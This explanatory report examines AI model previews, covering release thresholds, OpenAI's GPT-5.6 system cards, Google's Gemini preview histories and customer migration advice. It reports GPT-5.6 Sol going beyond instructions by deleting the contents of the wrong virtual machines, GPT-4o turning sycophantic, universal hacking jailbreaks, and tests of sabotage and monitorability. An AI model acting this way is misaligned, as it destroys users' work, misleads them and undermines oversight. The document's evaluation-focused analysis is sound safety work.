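The developer should choose one row in advance, such as 47,000 conversations with at most one case. If the developer starts with 30,000 and extends the preview whenever there are too many cases to pass, the model gets several chances. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 9% of the time over the three rows, instead of 5%. These figures assume that conversations are independent, so a real preview would need more conversations.

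Some faults should block promotion to general availability after a single case, no matter how much the model has been used. One example is an agent deleting a customer's database without asking.

OpenAI approved the preview and the full release of GPT-5.6 separately. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period", after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. It judged them again before general availability. This is sensible, because safeguards that are adequate for 20 vetted organisations may not be for everyone.

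### Changes between the preview and the finished product

An AI product combines a model with system instructions, safeguards and tools. If the developer changes any of these after the preview, the testers' experience may no longer apply.

Google put Gemini Omni Flash, a video generator, into preview on 30 June 2026 and made it generally available 58 days later as version 1.1. According to Google, the new version could also extend existing videos and produce videos at higher resolutions, two features that preview testers had not tried.

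New training is the riskiest change because it can unintentionally alter other behaviour, as it did when it made GPT-4o sycophantic. After new training, the developer should repeat all its safety tests, even if it shortens some of them.

New system instructions can matter almost as much. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what users asked for in programming tasks, and that instructions stressing persistence could make this worse. In one internal case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it deleted the contents of three others, possibly losing unsaved work. A developer that edits the instructions after a preview to make a model more persistent could therefore cause a fault that no tester saw.

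Removing instructions also calls for a new test. OpenAI had told earlier models to be extra careful not to overwrite users' changes to files, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on avoiding overwrites, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5, although both models completed 44% of the tasks correctly without overwriting anything.

New safeguards may block harmless requests that worked during the preview. If testers have agreed, the developer can replay their requests and count how many the new safeguards would block. The developer also needs to have people attack the new safeguards, since replaying ordinary requests won't show whether the safeguards stop an attack.

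### The two GPT-5.6 system cards

OpenAI's June and July system cards for GPT-5.6 share much of their text, including the harassment forecast and the results of the biology tests. These are the main differences:

| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Risky hacking content that the monitor caught, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| The same, for users' requests | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| The same, for the model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
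| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | None reported | Hacking skill, sabotage of safety research, ease of monitoring, safeguards |
| Private firms attacking the safeguards | External testers mentioned, without details | Four firms, with access from 3 June |
| What OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for | The preview | General availability |

OpenAI does not explain why the monitor's scores changed or say how many examples it used. If it used 1,000, each score would have a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points, so all three changes could be due to chance.

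In July OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. It admitted that this could inconvenience legitimate users, and let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Because the comparison is with previous models, it doesn't show whether OpenAI made the safeguards stricter during the preview.

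The most important additions came from the UK institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside them. OpenAI wrote in the June card that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them "in real attacks". It narrowed this to attacks on "hardened targets" in one passage of the July card but kept the older wording in the introduction.

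The institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find more. OpenAI's own automated search had also found jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and none after OpenAI's fixes, but that result covers only that jailbreak.

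A developer's choice of blocking conditions can therefore decide whether a preview ends. GPT-5.6 may well have met the condition that no *known* universal jailbreak still works, but it would probably have failed a stricter condition that skilled attackers cannot find a new universal jailbreak within a week. The weaker condition is easier to justify for GPT-5.6 than for a more dangerous model, because OpenAI had other defences, such as suspending accounts, and had found that the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself.

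In the July card, OpenAI credits the outside attackers, who began 23 days before the preview, but doesn't attribute any change to the preview or its partners. OpenAI had said the preview was partly meant to find wrongly blocked answers, but the card doesn't include a count of partners' blocked requests. OpenAI may have added the option to retry on another model in response to partners' complaints, though it doesn't say so. The preview may have been useful, but the card contains no evidence that it was. A paragraph on what partners reported and what OpenAI changed as a result would have been enough.

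### How Google's Gemini previews ended

Google's change log records when each model reached its API, so readers can follow previews from start to finish. The table also uses Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the log that runs to 3 December 2026.

| Model | First test release | Outcome | Days in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Stable on 17 June 2025, after several revisions | 84 |
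| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Replaced by another preview on 9 March 2026 | 111 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | No stable version or shutdown recorded | At least 351 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | No stable version or shutdown recorded | At least 287 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | Generally available on 7 May 2026 | 65 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 10 March 2026 | Generally available on 22 April 2026 | 43 |

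Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, appears to have reached general availability, although the image generator Gemini 3 Pro Image did. Google's next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, became generally available on 13 October 2026. For almost eleven months before that, Google's newest Pro model was always a preview.

Google released five other models, all Flash models, as generally available between May and September 2026, and its log shows no earlier preview of any of them. After the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was released, some developers found it too wordy, which is the kind of feedback previews are meant to collect. Google said that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released two months later, fixed the problem.

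Google sometimes edits old entries in the log. In September 2026, TechDevNotes, which tracks changes to Google's documentation, noticed that Google had changed the entry for Lyria 3.5, a music generator, from "public preview" to "generally available". The entry kept its original date of 3 September, so someone reading it now would not know there had been a preview.

### A flagship that stays in preview

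Although Google labeled Gemini 3.1 Pro a preview, customers could build products on it, and Google did too. In August 2026, Google Cloud listed it as one of two models that could run CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing security flaws.

When a company's flagship model is this widely used, the preview label is a poor guide to how finished the model is. It mainly describes the terms customers get, such as tighter request limits and only two weeks' notice before a shutdown. Google may have had a good reason to keep these terms, since a short notice period lets a developer move computing capacity from an old model to a better one sooner. But the log lists no new version of Gemini 3.1 Pro after February, so it is hard to see what Google was still testing.

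Customers can't assume that a stable model will last longer than a preview. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026 and redirected all requests to a newer model 56 days later. It plans to do the same to Argon on 15 December, 63 days after general availability. By comparison, Gemini 3 Pro lasted 111 days as a preview. Notice periods for stable models and previews have also converged. In February 2026 Google gave 103 days' notice that it would shut down its stable Gemini 2.0 models, but in December it gave Argon's customers 14 days.

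A developer could stop previews from becoming permanent by giving each one an expiry date, perhaps six months after release. By that date, the developer would have to make the model generally available, withdraw it or publish a reason for continuing the preview. Customers would still need a separate promise of minimum support for stable models, which the developer could otherwise withdraw soon after release.

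### Relying on a preview

Google announced on 26 February 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March. One customer pointed out in the forum thread for Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that this was only 11 days' notice, less than the two weeks Google promises for previews. The customer asked for a delay until 12 March, but Google shut the model down on the 9th.

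Others in the thread had trouble with the replacement. One had got only "unavailable" errors from it for days. Several people who used the old model for fiction found the new one worse at humour or emotion, and another found it much worse in Japanese. Complaint threads attract unhappy customers, so this one can't show how common these problems were. But the complaints are plausible, because a model can get worse at humour even as it improves at programming.

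Someone, apparently from Google, warned in the thread that requests for the old model would return an error after the shutdown. According to Google's log, the old name instead began to point to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Redirecting requests keeps customers' products running, but an error would have alerted customers who missed the announcement. With the redirect, they might have noticed only that the answers were different.

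Customers often try to avoid such surprises by "pinning" a version, which means requesting a model by its exact name instead of a general one such as "latest". This doesn't always work with previews. On 6 May 2025, Google made the name of its March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro point to the May version, even though the name included the date 03-25.

Small differences matter most when software acts on the answers automatically. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer said that a preview model was the core of its decision-making system and that even minor changes in output posed a serious risk. On the Gemini API, Google shut down that preview 18 days after releasing the stable version. Customers had an easier transition with Gemini Embedding 2, which converts text into numbers for searching. Google kept the preview's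 name working for more than six months after the stable release, and the two versions were compatible, so customers didn't have to rebuild their search indexes.

Choosing only stable models doesn't fully solve the problem. A customer asked on Google's developer forum what to do when Google planned to retire its stable Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro models in June 2026 while their successors were still previews. Google ended up keeping the 2.5 models until December. But in June, it gave customers of its older Veo video models 15 days' notice and told them to move to a preview or to a different Google platform.

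A customer can prepare for a preview's removal in several ways:

1. List every place where the software calls the model. One person in the Gemini 3 Pro thread had switched between models and no longer knew which parts of the code used which.
2. Save a few hundred real requests with the old model's answers, since it will be impossible to run the old model after the shutdown. Run some requests twice to see how much its answers vary anyway.
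3. Run the saved requests on the replacement. If none of 500 decisions changes, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 0.6% of similar decisions will.
4. Keep a second model ready, preferably from another company, and test it at full load.
5. Check the developer's release notes every week. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* covered only stable models, and announcements about previews were in the release notes.

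If switching models safely would take a customer longer than the notice period, it shouldn't use a preview for that job.

### A checklist for judging a preview

| Question | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| Did the developer set the length, amount of use, blocking faults and sign-off in advance? | Lowering the standard once the ratings look good |
| Did the testers include the kinds of people who will use the finished product? | Missing faults that affect only some groups, such as people seeking emotional support |
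| Was there enough use to reveal the rarest fault that matters? | Mistaking a small test without complaints for evidence of safety |
| Did the final version stay in testing long enough for slow problems to appear? | Missing harms such as emotional dependence |
| Did someone investigate every severe report, however few people made it? | Overlooking rare disasters, such as the deleted files in Windows |
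| Could experts' doubts stop the launch even if users were happy? | Releasing a model whose faults people enjoy, such as flattery |
| Did the developer try out conditions that would begin only at launch? | Surprises such as pranksters, or distress at the loss of an older model |
| Did the developer publish a safety card for the exact version when outsiders first got access? | Leaving testers unaware of known risks |
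| Did the developer retest every part that it changed after the preview? | Releasing a product that nobody has tested |
| Did the developer report what testers found and what it changed? | Passing off publicity as testing |
| Did customers get enough notice to test the replacement, and did a pinned name always reach the same model? | Breaking customers' products or silently changing their results |
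| Did the preview have an end date? | Keeping a widely used product on a test's weaker terms |
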